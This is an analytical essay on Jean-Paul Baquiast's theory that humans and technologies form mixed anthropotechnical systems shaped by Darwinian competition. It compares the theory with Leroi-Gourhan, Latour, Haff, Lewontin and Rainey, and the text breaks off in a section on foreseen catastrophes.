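# Jean-Paul Baquiast's theory of anthropotechnical systems and "Le paradoxe du sapiens"

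## Jean-Paul Baquiast and his book

The theory of anthropotechnical systems holds that humans and the technologies they live with form mixed entities, whose human and technical sides develop together, and that competition between these entities shapes the world more than anyone's intentions do. Its author, Jean-Paul Baquiast, is a French civil servant and writer who set it out around 2010 in a book, *Le paradoxe du sapiens* ("The paradox of sapiens"). Baquiast (2015), in *Sciences et technologies*, restated it in the last paragraph of an article about the future of technology. Some of the theory's vocabulary goes back to his first work on computing for the French state, more than forty years before that article.

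### From the Finance Ministry to artificial intelligence

Baquiast studied at the Institut d'études politiques in Paris, where he wrote a thesis on the US Department of Agriculture, and took a further diploma in public law. From 1960 to 1962 he attended the École nationale d'administration, the school that then trained France's senior officials. He then joined the Finance Ministry as a *contrôleur d'État*, an official who watches over the finances of public bodies. By 1971 he was on assignment to the Délégation à l'informatique, the government's office for computing policy. That September, at a meeting of a ministerial committee on computing, he handed out a colonel's article on modern methods of managing supplies. His job there seems to have been partly to persuade ministries that they could work differently.

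In the 1990s Baquiast turned to networks. In *Les inforoutes et les administrations publiques*, Baquiast (1997) argued that "information superhighways", as the Internet and similar networks were then called, would redefine the relations between the administration, businesses and citizens. He subtitled the article "a systemic or organicist approach". An organicist treats an institution as something like a living body, in which no part changes without affecting the rest. Baquiast's main example was public training policy, where he expected a new division of roles in informing people, setting up programmes and teaching. He thought the changes would show only in sectors of society that were already moving that way. The article is seven pages on public administration and offers no theory of the human species, but Baquiast was already treating people and networks as one system.

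In the late 1990s, Baquiast wrote a much longer text, *Rapport sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies de l'information et de la communication*, which advised Émile Zuccarelli, the minister for the civil service and state reform, on how the Internet would affect the French state. Baquiast conceded that readers might wonder why a technology called for so many ambitious reforms. He replied that the Internet was unlike other technologies. He described it as a wave of communication in all directions that was bound to change things, people and the relations between them.

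He organised the analysis around "convergence", by which he meant that old boundaries were falling and that things once separate would meet, overlap, clash and combine. He expected telephone, data and television networks to carry one another's traffic within three years in the developed world. National administrations would work with their European counterparts, with local authorities and with associations that did not yet exist. An administrative culture of hierarchy and legality would clash with a network culture of sharing and initiative, and law and politics would no longer keep pace with everyone else. Baquiast was right about the networks, but he also thought they were helping to bring about a "United States of Europe", in which national administrations would be merely regional, and that has not happened.

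In the report, unlike in his later theory, Baquiast was confident that people's decisions could bring about reform. He wrote that France had fallen behind because the people in charge had not accepted the necessary investments. He asked for at least one to three billion francs a year, over the next two or three years, to equip and train officials. He wanted the central ministries to encourage officials and citizens to work out the best uses for themselves, instead of deciding for them.

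One passage supports the opposite view. In it, he imagined a government asking one of its many regulating and coordinating commissions what to do about the Internet. The commission would answer according to its own logic, which is to regulate, coordinate, reform and prevent. Its behaviour follows from the kind of institution it is, whatever the government hoped for. By 2015 Baquiast had extended a similar idea to the whole of human history, and the reformer had largely disappeared from his account.

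Between the two texts he became involved in artificial intelligence (AI). AFIA, the French association for AI, listed him as a committee member in a bulletin from 2005 or later, along with Alain Cardon and Christophe Jacquemin. It was a body of specialists whose honorary members included Alain Colmerauer, one of the creators of the programming language Prolog. Baquiast was an administrator who had long been familiar with computing. Jacquemin also edited *Automates intelligents* ("intelligent automata"), an online review of science and technology, with him.

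### The book and the paradox in its title

The title *Le paradoxe du sapiens* resembles "sapient paradox", the name now given to a problem that the archaeologist Colin Renfrew formulated in 1996. Humans with modern bodies and genes appeared at least 60,000 years ago, and perhaps as many as 200,000, but the complex behaviour that people associate with modern humans began to gather pace only about 10,000 years ago. The problem is to explain why this took so long if the biological equipment was already in place.

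Baquiast's theory offers a possible answer to that question. If humans develop together with their tools, then modern behaviour needed not only a modern body but also tools, which had to accumulate. This does not explain why the accumulation was so slow at first and so fast later. The similarity between the two phrases does not show that Baquiast took his title from Renfrew.

A second reading is closer to the theory as Baquiast stated it in 2015. *Sapiens* is Latin for "wise", but on his account the species that gave itself this name lives in a world that nobody's wisdom directs. It would then be no surprise that the species can foresee a catastrophe and still fail to prevent it. This is a natural interpretation, but Baquiast does not use the word "paradox" or mention the book in the 2015 article. From this section on, this report describes the theory as presented in that article, supplemented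 by other texts of Baquiast's where they are named, and bases no claim about the theory on the book.

Baquiast worked outside academic philosophy, which is not so unusual for a French theorist of technology. In the 2018 collection *French Philosophy of Technology*, Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent point out that the subject long had no institutional existence in French universities. Until recently it had no chairs or journals of its own. Gilbert Simondon, now among the best-known French philosophers of technology, was for decades more familiar to architects, designers and ergonomics engineers than to philosophers, and Jacques Ellul was more famous in the United States than in France. The collection brought together a new generation of scholars, but none of its 23 chapters is about Baquiast. This is weak evidence about his reception in general, because the collection deals mainly with academic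 traditions, but it suggests that his term had not become part of the field's common vocabulary.

### The article of January 2015

The article appeared in *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique*, a French journal of political psychology, with the subtitle "essai de prospective". *Prospective* is the French term for long-range thinking about possible futures. In six pages, Baquiast forecasts developments in biology, "the artificial" and space. He treats these as major fields of science and technology, which in his view now transform societies, and their philosophies and morals, more powerfully than anything else. The article has no bibliography and almost no figures.

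In biology, Baquiast distinguishes organisms derived from natural strains, whose genes people have altered or exchanged, from organisms with wholly synthetic genomes. He expects the second kind, still exceptional in 2015, to become common alongside the first. He predicts that within half a century a large share of the species in contact with humans will have been partly or completely modified, and that the "historical" species will survive only as a kind of documentation. He expects changes to the human genome to follow. They will be marginal at first, made for medical reasons or to improve offspring, and will become more systematic as most people accept them for the gains in health, performance and lifespan. He thinks ethical objections will make the first researchers cautious but won't stop them.

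By the sciences of the artificial he means all those that aim first to "augment" and then to replace the living, the human and the conscious. He expects them to spread faster than genetic techniques, at an exponential rate, with the values of traditional humanism counting for little against them. He separates four lines of development for convenience, while insisting that they will merge:

- prostheses, which will begin as aids for disabled people and become something that anyone with enough money wants;
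- robots that adapt and decide for themselves, of which military drones are his first example;
- the "digital doubles" that people leave behind them in telephone and Internet records, together with the software that exploits these traces;
- artificial brains, which researchers would build by observing and modelling the human one.

Baquiast reports that many specialists expected a humanoid robot with such a brain, and with access to all the information on the Internet, within 20 to 30 years. He points to two large projects, the European Human Brain Project and the American BRAIN initiative, as the way to achieve this. The general expectation has held up better than the method he described. Developers of the most capable AI systems of the following decade trained large neural networks on text and other data, and did not need a working model of the human brain.

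The pages on space are the most loosely argued. Baquiast expects states to keep investing, for reasons of power and from an almost irrational desire for knowledge. He then discusses humanity's need to take refuge elsewhere if a cosmic catastrophe threatens the Earth, a theme he himself places at the edge of science fiction. Relativity rules out a journey even to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, with the technology of this century or the next. He hopes that a future union of relativity with quantum physics might remove some of the obstacles. Here too he makes mistakes. He calls everything below 35,000 kilometres "sub-orbital", although satellites there are in orbit, and he gives the American military doctrine of "full-spectrum dominance" as "full spatial dominance". Neither mistake affects the theory of anthropotechnical systems, but they are a reminder that this is a generalist's essay.

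Baquiast sets out the theory in the five-sentence conclusion. He argues that humans have developed in symbiosis with their technologies since certain evolved australopithecines (early relatives of humans in Africa) used the first tools. He says this is forgotten in the common prediction that the machines humans have helped to create will soon surpass them. The symbiosis gives rise to mixed entities "que nous avons nommées systèmes anthropotechniques" (which we have named anthropotechnical systems). The perfect tense shows that he regarded the term as already established in his work. He concludes that Darwinian competition between these entities shapes the Earth, for better or for worse.

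Baquiast presents the theory at the end of the forecast, as a comment on it. He does not derive it from the three surveys, and they do not test it. All his predictions could come true because a few governments and companies had deliberately planned the changes, in which case the theory would be wrong. The conclusion is also in tension with a passage a few pages earlier, where he wrote that artificial technologies would fairly soon become autonomous and might escape the usual political controls. That sounds like machines separating from humans, the picture he objects to at the end. The two passages are consistent only if a technology can escape a government's control and still depend on the people who live with it.

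### An older idea: Leroi-Gourhan

The idea that humans evolved with their tools predates 2010. Its best-known French source is André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986), an ethnologist and prehistorian. In *L'Homme et la matière* (1943) he compared the techniques of peoples all over the world and distinguished technical *tendencies* from technical *facts*. A tendency is a general direction that follows from the task and the materials, so it is predictable and the same everywhere. A flint held in the hand tends to acquire a handle, and a load dragged along on two poles tends to acquire wheels. A fact is the particular object that a particular people makes. Nobody can predict it in detail, because it depends on local materials, neighbours and the people's own traditions. The distinction explains why groups that never met can arrive at similar tools, and why each group's tools are still slightly different.

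Twenty years later, in *Le Geste et la parole* (1964–65), he extended the argument to the evolution of the body. Upright walking freed the hands to take over work that other animals do with their jaws, and this left the face free for speech. The large brain came afterwards. Leroi-Gourhan relied here on stone tools found in East Africa with the remains of a small-brained australopithecine. From then on, he argued, humans kept moving functions out of their bodies: cutting passed from the teeth to the blade, effort from the muscles to animals and engines, and memory from the brain to writing and eventually to machines.

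Baquiast's conclusion starts from the same idea, and also refers to the australopithecines, although he does not cite Leroi-Gourhan. He could easily have found the idea elsewhere. Loeve and colleagues list the anthropological approach to technology, including the study of early humans, as one of the five main characteristics of French work in the field. They also describe a group at the technological university of Compiègne that holds that technology partly constitutes human thought.

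Baquiast's own contribution is the idea of competition. A tendency in Leroi-Gourhan's sense doesn't require rivals. A people alone on an island would still eventually put a handle on the flint, because the handle makes it a better tool. In Baquiast's account, humans and their techniques form units, and competition between these units shapes the world. Leroi-Gourhan would explain a technology's success mostly by the physical problem and the traditions of the people who face it, while Baquiast would also consider the rivals and what the winner gained at their expense.

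Leroi-Gourhan also offered more evidence than Baquiast. He supported his idea of tendencies with a two-volume comparative catalogue of tools and techniques. Baquiast's 2015 article covers the competition between anthropotechnical systems in a single sentence and gives no example of one defeating another.

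## What an anthropotechnical system is

Baquiast's definition of an anthropotechnical system includes the symbiosis of humans with their tools, the mixed entities that arise from it, and the "anthropological determinisms" and "technological determinisms" that evolve in parallel within those entities. He does not explain any of these terms, and most of them can be read in more than one way.

### The definition, term by term

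In biology, symbiosis is a long and close association between organisms of different species, such as the fungus and the alga in a lichen. A hammer is not an organism and gains nothing from the carpenter, so "symbiosis" is a metaphor here. It means that humans depend on their tools and that humans and tools have changed each other over a very long time.

There is a fair case that tool use shaped human evolution. Dubois (2020) argues that a Darwinian account of human origins works only if it includes the technical behaviour of the early hominins, the species on the human branch after its split from the other great apes. Using tools changed the conditions in which these species lived, and selection then favoured individuals who used them well. Dubois explains two later stages of human evolution by neoteny, the retention of juvenile traits in adults, which he treats as a slow biological response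 to tool use. Baquiast's starting date is also plausible. Archaeologists have found stone tools at Lomekwi in Kenya that are about 3.3 million years old, half a million years older than any known fossil of the genus *Homo*.

But this is a symbiosis between a whole lineage and technique in general, whereas Baquiast's "mixed entities" are many separate human-technical units that exist side by side today. The long history of humans and tools does not imply that the present world divides into such units. Baquiast needs a further argument for that, and the article does not contain one.

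Baquiast writes that anthropotechnical systems "se mettent en place", roughly "fall into place", which doesn't imply that anyone set them up. But he also says the technologies "serve as instruments", so there are still users with purposes. The two phrases are consistent if each person uses a tool for some purpose while the system as a whole has none.

The "determinisms" are the causes of the system's behaviour. On the most natural reading, the anthropological ones come from biology, drives and social habits, and the technological ones come from what a technique makes possible, requires or rewards. Baquiast's pages on digital traces illustrate both, although he does not connect the examples with the definition. One anthropological cause is the hope of becoming better known, which leads people to give away information about themselves. A technological cause is the volume of images that networks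 of surveillance cameras produce. No staff could watch them all, so whoever installs the cameras soon needs software to sort the images, and later to decide what to do about them. Neither cause strictly compels anyone, so "pressures" would be a safer word than "determinisms".

Historians use the term "technological determinism" for the thesis that technology drives social change and society mostly adapts. Baquiast's definition differs because it gives human causes equal weight. The rest of the article is less balanced, and it opens by ranking science and technology above every other force for change.

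Baquiast presumably uses "in parallel" to mean that the two sets of causes change over the same period and in response to each other, which biologists call coevolution. The phrase is the least apt in the definition because it suggests that the two sets never interact, in which case they would produce two separate histories and no mixed entity.

### An example: road traffic

Road traffic is a convenient example of an anthropotechnical system, though Baquiast's article does not apply the term to it or to any other particular thing. Its human parts include drivers, mechanics, car workers, oil company staff, road engineers and traffic police. Its technical parts include vehicles, roads, signs, filling stations and refineries.

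Human limits shape the technology. Drivers take about a second to react, get tired and look away, so engineers build wide lanes, crash barriers and large signs. According to Augello (2005), road users build neither the roads nor the vehicles, and they are not responsible for the weather, roadworks or faulty signs. Their job is to make the right decision about whatever they meet. In his view, the vehicle, the network and traffic management should help them do so, and should even make up for their smallest errors. Manufacturers who follow this advice design cars to compensate for weaknesses in human attention.

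The technology shapes the humans in return, but more slowly. A car lets a family live ten kilometres from work. Once enough families do this, shops and employers move to where there is room to park. Neighbours who used to walk or take the bus now need a car too, and the bus runs less often because it has lost passengers. The new drivers want better roads, which make driving more useful still. Most of these people only wanted a house with a garden or a cheaper site for a supermarket, but together their choices produced a town where nobody can buy bread without driving.

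Baquiast's concept seems suited to this sort of process, but governments also planned motorways and taxed fuel deliberately. About two-thirds of households in Paris have no car. People in a dense city with a good metro have different reasons for owning or not owning a car than people in a suburb, and public authorities built the metro deliberately. A defender of the theory would have to show that the planners were mostly responding to pressures from within the system.

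The definition also does not make clear when a changed system counts as a new one. If electric cars replace petrol cars, refineries and most filling stations are no longer part of the system, but roads, suburbs and driving licences still are. This could be described as the old system with a new part or as a new system that has defeated the old one. The difference is important for a theory about competition.

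### Where a system ends

Drivers and roads clearly belong to the traffic system. The weather affects traffic every day, but traffic has no noticeable effect on tomorrow's weather, so it makes sense to leave the weather out. Over a century, exhaust gases do affect the climate, so the answer depends partly on the period considered. A steel mill is harder to place because car makers depend on it, but it also sells to builders and would probably survive the end of the car as a smaller business.

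In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon suggested a way of dealing with such cases. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the parts within each of its subsystems interact much more strongly with one another than with parts elsewhere. Such boundaries are a matter of degree, but this is not a serious problem, since people can count cities even though their edges are vague.

Because Baquiast's determinisms *evolve*, a person and a device must also change each other's development, not just act on each other at some moment. This requirement excludes some things that the phrase "mixed entity" alone would include.

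Carpentry is an anthropotechnical system because carpenters, toolmakers, nails and building methods have shaped one another over generations. This mutual shaping appears only at the level of the trade. A person hanging a picture with a hammer is not such a system, because the hammer changes what the person can do but the person does not change the design of hammers.

The same is true of a pacemaker, which is more surprising because it is so closely connected to the body. The device senses the heartbeat and sends a pulse when the heart fails to beat in time, and the heart responds at once. But the patient and the device do not develop together in any interesting sense. The development takes place among patients in general, cardiologists, manufacturers and whoever pays. Payment matters because, as *L'homme augmenté existe déjà* observes, even in California many people who probably own a smartphone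 cannot afford decent medical care, let alone a costly implant. A physical connection to the body is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an anthropotechnical system.

Mutual shaping is not enough to make two groups part of the same anthropotechnical system. An army and its weapons makers seem to be an ideal example of such a system. The army asks for a weapon, the makers build it, and the weapon changes the army's training and tactics, which leads to the next request. The armed drones that Baquiast discusses have gone through this cycle. But the enemy has gone through it too, and each side designs its weapons in answer to the other's, so two armies in an arms race shape each other as thoroughly as either shapes its suppliers. If mutual shaping were sufficient, the rivals would form a single system, and there would be no competition between systems.

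Something else must separate a partner from a rival, and the best candidate is shared fate. An army tends to prosper or suffer along with its main supplier, but not with its enemy. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed common fate in 1958 as one of the signs that a collection of people forms a real entity, and the idea extends easily to groups of people and machines. It doesn't settle every case, since a manufacturer that sells to both sides profits from the arms race whoever wins and belongs fully to neither army's system.

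The last hard case is a company whose software trades shares without human approval. Baquiast mentions high-frequency trading as a field where software already makes decisions that people had thought were reserved for humans. No human takes part in individual trades, but humans are still part of the system. Programmers revise the software when a rival's is faster, managers rent server space near the exchange's computers, and the owners gain or lose money on the trades. The company therefore passes both tests. It would stop being an anthropotechnical system only if the software maintained itself and nobody had a stake in the result.

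A usable criterion would thus require both that the people and the technical things have repeatedly altered each other's development and that they mostly gain and lose together. Baquiast proposes no such criterion, and without one his concept excludes very little that is human, since every family has a kitchen, every church has a building, and even a hermit wears clothes. If all of these count, "competition between anthropotechnical systems" is just a new name for competition between human groups, which historians have described since Thucydides. The criterion makes the concept narrower and more useful, but anyone applying the theory must still draw the boundary of each system before looking at who won. Otherwise, they could always redraw the boundary around the winner.

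### Anthropotechnique, Latour and Haff

French writers also use "anthropotechnique" as a noun with another meaning, the technical modification of human beings. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois used it in this sense in *De l'anthropologie à l'anthropotechnique ?* (2005), an article in an issue of the journal *Tumultes* on "the making of the human". In the title, he asks whether the study of the human is giving way to its technical production. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk made the corresponding German word famous in 1999 with a lecture that touched on genetic selection, and he later extended it to the exercises by which people train themselves. German engineers use the word for designing machines to suit their operators.

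Baquiast uses "anthropotechnical system" for something that people are part of, whether or not anyone alters a body, while Hottois uses "anthropotechnique" for something that people do to people. Road traffic is an anthropotechnical system even though it doesn't require changing drivers' bodies. Editing a gene to improve a child is anthropotechnique in Hottois's sense, but it does not make the child an anthropotechnical system. The two senses are especially easy to confuse in the 2015 article because so much of it deals with modified genomes and prostheses before the term appears at the end.

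Bruno Latour (1947–2022), a French sociologist and philosopher, comes much closer to Baquiast's idea. His essay "On Technical Mediation" (1994) discusses the American debate over whether guns kill people or people kill people, and rejects both answers. Latour argued that a person holding a gun is a different actor from the same person without it, and may acquire an aim that neither the person nor the gun had before. For example, someone who only wanted to hurt another person may now want to kill them. He concluded that action should be attributed to humans and nonhumans in combination. Baquiast would presumably agree that the person and the technology have to be studied together.

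Baquiast sorts the causes inside a system into anthropological and technological ones. Latour thought this sorting was a mistake, because each side already contains a great deal of the other. The car that corrects its driver's errors supports Latour's view. Its automatic brake exists because drivers make mistakes, so it is hard to say whether the brake is a technological cause or a human one. Latour also didn't need to draw boundaries around systems, since he followed the connections from one participant to the next for as long as they explained something. Baquiast does need boundaries, because his systems are rivals and rivals have to be distinct from one another.

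The American geologist Peter Haff describes a single global system with no rivals. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, defines the technosphere as the interlinked network of all the world's humans and technological artefacts, and describes it as undesigned, autonomous and possessed of agency. By "autonomous" he means that none of the people in the system directs how the whole runs, not that machines act without people. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, points out that several twentieth-century thinkers had already noticed that technology was becoming a global phenomenon.

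Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, summarises this behaviour in six rules:

- inaccessibility: large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence their human parts;
- impotence: most humans cannot significantly influence large technological systems;
- control: a human cannot control a system that has a greater range of behaviours than the human has;
- reciprocity: a human can interact directly only with things of roughly human size;
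- performance: most humans must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere going;
- provision: the technosphere must provide most humans with surroundings in which they can survive and function.

Much of this is an argument about scale. A national tax system is too large to deal with a taxpayer directly, so it works through letters, forms and officials, which are about the right size to deal with a person. The taxpayer, likewise, can argue with an official but not with the system. The rules of performance and provision then describe an exchange, in which people keep the technosphere running and it keeps most of them alive. This describes mutual dependence more exactly than Baquiast's "symbiosis" does, and it does not require competition.

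Haff also avoids most of the boundary problem by choosing a single system that includes every human and every artefact. He still has to determine what counts as a part of that system, a question he took up in December 2018 on his blog, *Being Human in the Anthropocene*. But a single technosphere has no population of rivals for selection to act on, so a Darwinian explanation is not available at that level.

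The two pictures may be compatible, with Baquiast's systems as parts of Haff's, but they differ on how separate those parts are. Apple and Samsung compete for the same phone buyers, and Samsung also makes screens for Apple's phones. For Haff, this is an ordinary connection within one network. Baquiast would have to say which of the two competitors the screen factory belongs to.

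## Whether these systems evolve by Darwinian competition

If we could settle which factory belongs to which system, there would be separate, rival anthropotechnical systems, and we could ask how they compete. Baquiast writes that "c'est la compétition darwinienne entre ces entités qui façonne le monde terrestre" (it is Darwinian competition between these entities that shapes the Earth), for better and for worse. With this emphatic French construction, he presents competition as the main cause, where a more cautious writer would have called it one influence among several.

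Baquiast does not explain what varies between the systems, what they pass on, or what would count as their offspring. Competition often involves no offspring. For example, two armies can fight until one surrenders without either producing new armies. Calling the competition between these systems "Darwinian" is therefore a further claim that needs checking.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test comes from the American evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

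- variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour;
- differences in success: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates;
- inheritance: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three principles hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin pointed out that the principles do not mention genes or even organisms. Inheritance may be cultural, and anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve, so the principles do not rule out anthropotechnical systems.

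Natural selection does not require competition in the ordinary sense. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they need and one divides faster, that strain will make up a growing share of the total. This is natural selection, although neither strain took anything from the other. Competition and Darwinian evolution are therefore separate, and Baquiast's theory requires both.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later refined the conditions, observing that reproductive success need not be inherited. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops making any difference. He also argued that inheritance does not require exact copying, only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of different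 generations do. This generous standard helps Baquiast's case, since no company or city copies another exactly.

### Variation and success

Anthropotechnical systems vary. A city built around the metro differs from one built around the car, and armies differ in their weapons and how they use them. Some systems also succeed more than others, and small differences add up.

In an invented example, system A starts with 10 units of a 100-unit market and grows by 8% a year, while system B starts with the other 90 and grows by 3%.

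| | Size of A | Size of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After 30 years | 101 | 218 | 32% |
| After 60 years | 1,013 | 530 | 66% |

The ratio of A to B rises by just under 5% each year (1.08/1.03), and A overtakes B in the 47th year. Nobody has to want this result, since A's customers may only have wanted a cheaper product and B's managers may have been pleased with sixty years of steady growth.

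This is the kind of success Baquiast's claim requires, but it is only sorting. After sixty years there are still two systems, and one has grown faster. Neither has had offspring, so neither has passed anything on. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, in which disease kills more individuals of one type than of another and none of them reproduce. The proportions change, but he largely agrees with those who deny that such "culling" is enough for evolution by natural selection.

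The growth curve cannot show whether the competition is Darwinian, because real reproduction can produce the same kind of curve. In another of his cases, every individual splits into two of its own type, type A every day and type B every two days. A therefore doubles each day, while B grows by a factor of about 1.41. The arithmetic is the same as in the market, but here the growth consists of new individuals that inherited their type.

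The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Natural Selection* describes Darwin's process as a cycle that may explain adaptation when it repeats. Inheritance matters because it makes a successful variant the starting point for further variants, and over many rounds this can produce something that none of the original systems had. Without inheritance, sorting can only change the proportions of the systems that already exist.

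The reason A grew faster also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural selection requires the varying trait to cause the difference in reproduction rates. Otherwise the change may be drift, the effect of chance. The trait was responsible if A grew because its technology suited its workers, but probably not if A grew because it happened to be based in a country that discovered oil.

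Biologists can sometimes settle this by experiment. Lewontin describes how Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage came from its resistance to the chemical. Historians cannot rerun the twentieth century without the oil. They can at best compare many companies or cities, which Baquiast does not attempt.

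### What a system could pass on

Inheritance is the hardest condition of Darwinian evolution for anthropotechnical systems to meet. Lyon's road traffic did not descend from that of Paris, and most states have no offspring either. Settler colonies came closest, since the colonists brought laws, crops, animals and tools from the parent country, but there are too few of them to support a general theory.

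Companies are a better case. Employees who leave to found their own company take habits and technical knowledge with them, and the new company often resembles the old one. The economist Steven Klepper traced the ancestry of early American car makers and found that the leading companies produced the most spin-offs, which tended to do better than other newcomers. This is close to Lewontin's correlation between parents and offspring. A car maker and its factories can also reasonably be called an anthropotechnical system, because the people and the machines have shaped one another and mostly prosper together. So at least some of these systems seem to meet all three conditions.

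In many other cases, people copy a technique. In the 1960s shipping lines began to move goods in standard steel containers. Felixstowe, then a small English port, built a container terminal early and grew, while the old docks of east London closed one after another. This was sorting among ports, but meanwhile ports all over the world adopted the container and the cranes that lift it. Only the container left "descendants", thousands of them, so if anything evolved here, it was the technique, with the ports as its environment.

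The distinction affects who benefits. In Lewontin's example, an abnormal particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell, but a fungus with only the abnormal kind dies. Selection among particles favours the abnormal kind, while selection among whole fungi works against it. Similarly, a technique could spread through companies or states while leaving them worse off, for instance if it helped each department win a larger budget. This gives Baquiast's phrase "for better and for worse" a more exact meaning than he did, namely that a technique's spread does not imply a benefit to the system, still less to the people in it.

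Lewontin was wary of extending the theory in this way, writing in 1970 that there was a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual but almost no direct evidence for it. Biologists have since found more evidence, including in experiments where groups of microbes evolved simple multicellular life cycles. But those experiments concern microbes, and each proposed unit needs its own evidence.

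### Could humans and AI become one individual?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has worked out the conditions under which humans and a technology would reproduce as a single unit. A transition in individuality occurs when things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new whole that reproduces as a unit. Cells became multicellular organisms in this way. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, an opinion article in the French journal *Comptes Rendus. Biologies*, Rainey (2026) asks whether the new part could be something the lineage itself produced, such as AI.

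Most things that a lineage produces do not lead to such a transition, and Rainey includes tools, language and cultural practices among them. They change the conditions in which humans evolve, and may themselves evolve in a roughly Darwinian way, but they have not created new evolutionary individuals. Transmissible cancers went further. A tumour that spreads between dogs began as the cells of one animal and became a separate lineage, with its own mutations and history of selection. It remains a parasite, but it shows that a new lineage can start inside an old one.

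Rainey distinguishes three routes for humans and AI:

- *AI that persists without reproducing.* AI systems coordinate human affairs, and their developers retrain and update them. They affect which humans do well, but the combination of human and AI has no offspring. Rainey thinks that current large language models broadly fit this description.
- *AI that replicates.* AI systems form lineages that vary and pass on their traits, and humans come to depend on them. For the partnership to last, the interests of the two sides must be aligned, probably with some means of punishing or avoiding bad partners.
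- *AI that children inherit.* Under a stable rule, each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used, including what those systems had learned. The AI does not have to enter the child's genes.

Rainey concludes that humans and AI could form a new evolutionary individual by replication or by inheritance. Persistent AI would mostly just change the conditions of selection, though he allows one borderline case, in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. His criterion throughout is that the combination itself must have parents and offspring, wherever its parts came from. Humans would not necessarily be in charge of the result. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and became subordinate to the nucleus, and Rainey thinks humans could end up in a similar position.

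He calls the analysis speculative. The routes may also be less distinct than they appear in the list. Developers already copy openly available models and train new versions from them, which looks like descent with modification. But people do the copying, and Rainey accepts that it would be unclear what counts as reproduction for artefacts.

The inheritance route comes closest to Baquiast's mixed entities. It begins with humans making a tool, as his account does, and ends with a unit whose human and technical parts develop together. But Rainey's unit is a person with an AI system, while the systems that matter to Baquiast's theory are mostly much larger. And if Rainey is right about tools, three million years of living with them have not brought about the transition.

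In a short passage on businesses, which are nearer in scale, Rainey notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense, a stricter view than Klepper's spin-offs might suggest. AI could change this. If a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions were stored in a portable AI system, someone could install it elsewhere, recruit new staff and create a second company much like the first. Market competition might then favour the businesses that produced such descendants most reliably, and these would probably hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. That would be Darwinian competition between anthropotechnical systems in nearly the full sense, but Rainey describes it as a possibility, whereas Baquiast claimed that such competition already shapes the Earth.

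### Plans, copies and mergers

Natural selection seems to be the wrong explanation for anthropotechnical systems if people arrange so much of them on purpose. Unlike bacteria, the managers of a company can plan. They can study or buy a rival, copy its best product, or abandon a failing business before it collapses. Governments also plan their armies and power grids.

The best reply is that selection can act on deliberate plans too. Godfrey-Smith sees no need for variation to be random. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. In the early 1900s, American companies sold steam, electric and petrol cars, and each company had reasons for its choice. Those reasons explain why all three kinds were on sale, but not why petrol cars were soon almost the only kind left, since the makers of steam cars had planned too.

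This reply has a limit, because selection may explain less when the variation is directed, as Godfrey-Smith also says. If managers could reliably foresee which plan would work, they would all adopt it, leaving little to select. So the better people are at predicting success, the less selection matters. People are often bad at predicting it in a new industry, but a city that builds a metro under its busiest streets has a fairly good idea of who will use it.

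Copying and merging are a bigger problem for the theory than planning because they weaken inheritance. If every company adopts the best practice in its industry within a year or two, a spin-off will resemble its parent no more than it resembles any other company, and it fails even Godfrey-Smith's generous test. Mergers alone don't rule out Darwinian evolution, since one of the great transitions in the history of life was a merger of two microbes. But where companies are constantly bought, split and recombined, there may be no lineages. Practices would still spread and change, so the theory would then be about practices rather than companies.

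Baquiast's claim is therefore literally true of a few systems at most, such as companies whose spin-offs resemble them. For most large systems, including road traffic and states, "Darwinian" is an analogy. A weaker version of the claim holds much more widely: systems grow at different rates, people copy what seems to work, and the outcome is often one that nobody chose.

Even the weaker form does not establish that competition is what shapes the Earth. In the invented market, the total grows more than fifteenfold in sixty years. B loses most of its share but still ends up almost six times as large as it began. If both systems burn coal, the effect on the climate depends on the total. Competition explains the split between A and B, but part of the damage comes from growth in demand that would have enlarged B even without A.

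## Loss of control, foreseen catastrophes and artificial intelligence

The managers of both companies in that market may know perfectly well what burning coal does to the climate, and burn it anyway. Baquiast's theory suggests an explanation for such foreseen catastrophes, meaning disasters that people predict on good evidence and still do not prevent. He does not set it out as an argument, so the following is a reconstruction:

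1. People act as parts of anthropotechnical systems.
2. Competition between these systems sets the course that the systems take.
3. Knowing of a danger does not give anyone the power to stop the system that produces it.
4. So people can foresee a catastrophe and still fail to prevent it.

The first two premises come from the end of Baquiast's 2015 article. The third is an inference, and his closest statement to it is that artificial technologies may escape "classic" political controls. The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third premise, but Baquiast needs the other two to explain why knowledge gives people so little power. People also fail to prevent disasters because they don't believe the warnings or cannot afford the remedy, and those failures are not evidence for his theory.

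### The catastrophes in the article

The only catastrophe Baquiast discusses is a cosmic one that would force humanity to take refuge away from the Earth. He mentions the Lifeboat Foundation, an American association that develops disaster scenarios and possible protections, and he expects the need for a refuge to justify even research with no immediate use.

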